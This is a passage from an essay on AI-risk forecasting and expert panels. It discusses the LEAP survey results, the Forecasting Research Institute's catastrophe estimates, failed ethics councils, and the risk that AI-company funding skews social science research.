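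*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, had already addressed why anyone should expect them to foresee progress in AI, given that a long-running study had found political experts worse at prediction than crude extrapolation. Its answer was that progress in many technologies is regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

None of this helps much in judging the risk of catastrophe. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good record does not show whose estimate of extinction to believe. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put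 it at 0.12 per cent.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about once a month. One early question asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median estimate was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

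Some forecasts were low only because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Others rested on the belief that LLMs could not do creative mathematics, which the events of November 2026 contradict. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. If technical knowledge gave a large advantage on this question, the computer scientists should have stood out.

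In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from 2025 about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with earlier technologies, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

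Panellists also predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If artificial general intelligence comes this century, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. These dates are harder to interpret because forecasters were asked when most of the panel would agree that it exists, which is a prediction about other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was criticized for a similar framing problem in the first survey. A blogger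 who writes as titotal explained the error in detail, and the institute improved its report in response to outside criticism.

In the ninth survey, in May and June, respondents estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates of 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. The public thought such an event much less likely than the experts did, although people who want to leave the public out of these decisions often suppose that it exaggerates the danger. The public was still gloomier about AI in general, with 42 per cent expecting a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 57.5 per cent of experts.

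The survey also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability for such an event by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how fast AI will progress. Technical knowledge matters for judging that, but both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought rapid progress was dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

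The best forecaster may soon be an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems will probably rank above superforecasters on part of its benchmark. A committee could use them cheaply, but they have no more of a track record in forecasting catastrophes than people do.

### Slow and political panels

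Large mixed panels have sometimes gone badly. Between 2005 and 2008, about 400 authors from many disciplines wrote an international assessment of agricultural science, backed by the World Bank and the United Nations. Biotechnology companies withdrew before it was finished because they objected to how the draft treated genetically modified crops, and the United States, Canada and Australia declined to endorse the result in full.

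In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, whose eight members included a philosopher, a psychologist and the president of a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees objected to the think tank's president, and the company dissolved the council within about ten days. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, which took ten months. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, was asked to help draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He later wrote that members from industry had insisted on removing the phrase, and the guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

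These cases show that choosing members can be a political fight and that negotiation can weaken a text. But in Metzinger's account the pressure came from industry, and by his count only four of the 52 members were ethicists. A panel made up only of AI companies' engineers would have had the same industry interests and no member to object to them. The British scientists who advised on the Cumbrian sheep were a narrow group who could act quickly, and they were wrong about the soil.

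Inclusion doesn't have to be slow. In four weeks, LEAP's second survey collected answers from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 people from policy think tanks. Later surveys took about three weeks. The panellists answer separately and don't have to agree on a text, so nobody can negotiate a finding out of the results. This method works for forecasts and estimates of harm, but not for deciding what a government should do.

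The complaint that wide panels weigh disciplines instead of evidence partly applies to LEAP. Its median gives each expert the same weight, so the result depends on how many people the organisers recruit from each field. If economists and computer scientists disagreed sharply, recruiting 40 more economists could shift the median without any new evidence about AI. But unlike a committee that reserves seats for disciplines and then votes, LEAP publishes each group's answers separately, so readers can see whether this matters, and organisers can weight answers by past accuracy where people have a record.

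### Who pays the social scientists

Even useful outside critics may not stay independent. In September 2026 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans argued in the New York Times that AI companies are gaining influence over social science just as the US government is withdrawing from it. Summarizing the argument in Programmable Mutter, Farrell writes that the Trump administration is ending the National Science Foundation's funding for political science, economics and sociology, while OpenAI and Anthropic promise enormous sums for research on the move to an AI economy. O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, puts Anthropic's offer at $200 million. Matias (2026) quotes a warning that a world in which the industry pays for this research and the public does not "will skew public debate".

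Farrell, Gopnik and Evans argue from history. The social sciences grew out of the upheavals of the industrial revolution, when people wanted reliable information about what machines were doing to society, and they think research on AI should likewise start from the public interest. Farrell also suspects that some company leaders know their plans are unpopular and want help making them easier to accept. He thinks public money would not be enough, because the social sciences still rely too much on nineteenth-century ideas.

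Al Bayan's column *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* ("Will economists fall into the trap of money and data?") includes the companies' side. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, says that committing to a method in advance prevents the company from hiding unwelcome results. One researcher thinks the grants are too small to make leading academics alter or suppress findings. Many of the economists are on leave from universities and have reputations to protect. The companies also share more data than earlier technology firms did, though not so much that they give up their advantage.

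Universities have also been slow to take up the subject. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* reports that two months into the 2020 pandemic, close to a third of the working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research were about covid. Even in 2024, the bureau published more papers on covid than on AI. One prominent academic was shocked by how few colleagues had tried to talk to the AI companies. If the companies had hired nobody, there might simply have been less research.

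The companies' replies deal with the danger that a researcher will skew a result, but money can distort a field even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 economists each publish one paper a year, 50 on how AI raises productivity and 50 on how it harms workers. A company gives grants to 20 of the productivity researchers, who can then each publish three a year. The field now produces 90 papers a year on productivity and 50 on harm, so productivity's share has risen from 50 to 64 per cent. Nobody has hidden or altered a result, and fixing the methods in advance would not have prevented the shift.

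Access to data can have the same effect. Al Bayan's column cites a study which found that European research using data from online platforms focused disproportionately on effects on consumers and paid less attention to issues such as workers' rights. The column also asks whether an AI company would support a researcher who finds that AI discourages people from learning skills as eagerly as one who finds that it helps people start businesses.

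Working for an AI company can be a more direct problem. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the stochastic parrots paper or remove the names of Google employees. She objected and soon lost her job. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Gebru is a computer scientist, and AI companies pay far more computer scientists than sociologists. Concern about financial dependence therefore doesn't justify preferring technical experts, though it does justify asking who pays each member of a panel, whatever their field.

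Public grants would make researchers less dependent on AI companies for money, but not for data, because the companies would still hold the records of how people use their chatbots. Governments could require them to share those records with researchers the companies did not choose. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give data to researchers approved by a regulator.
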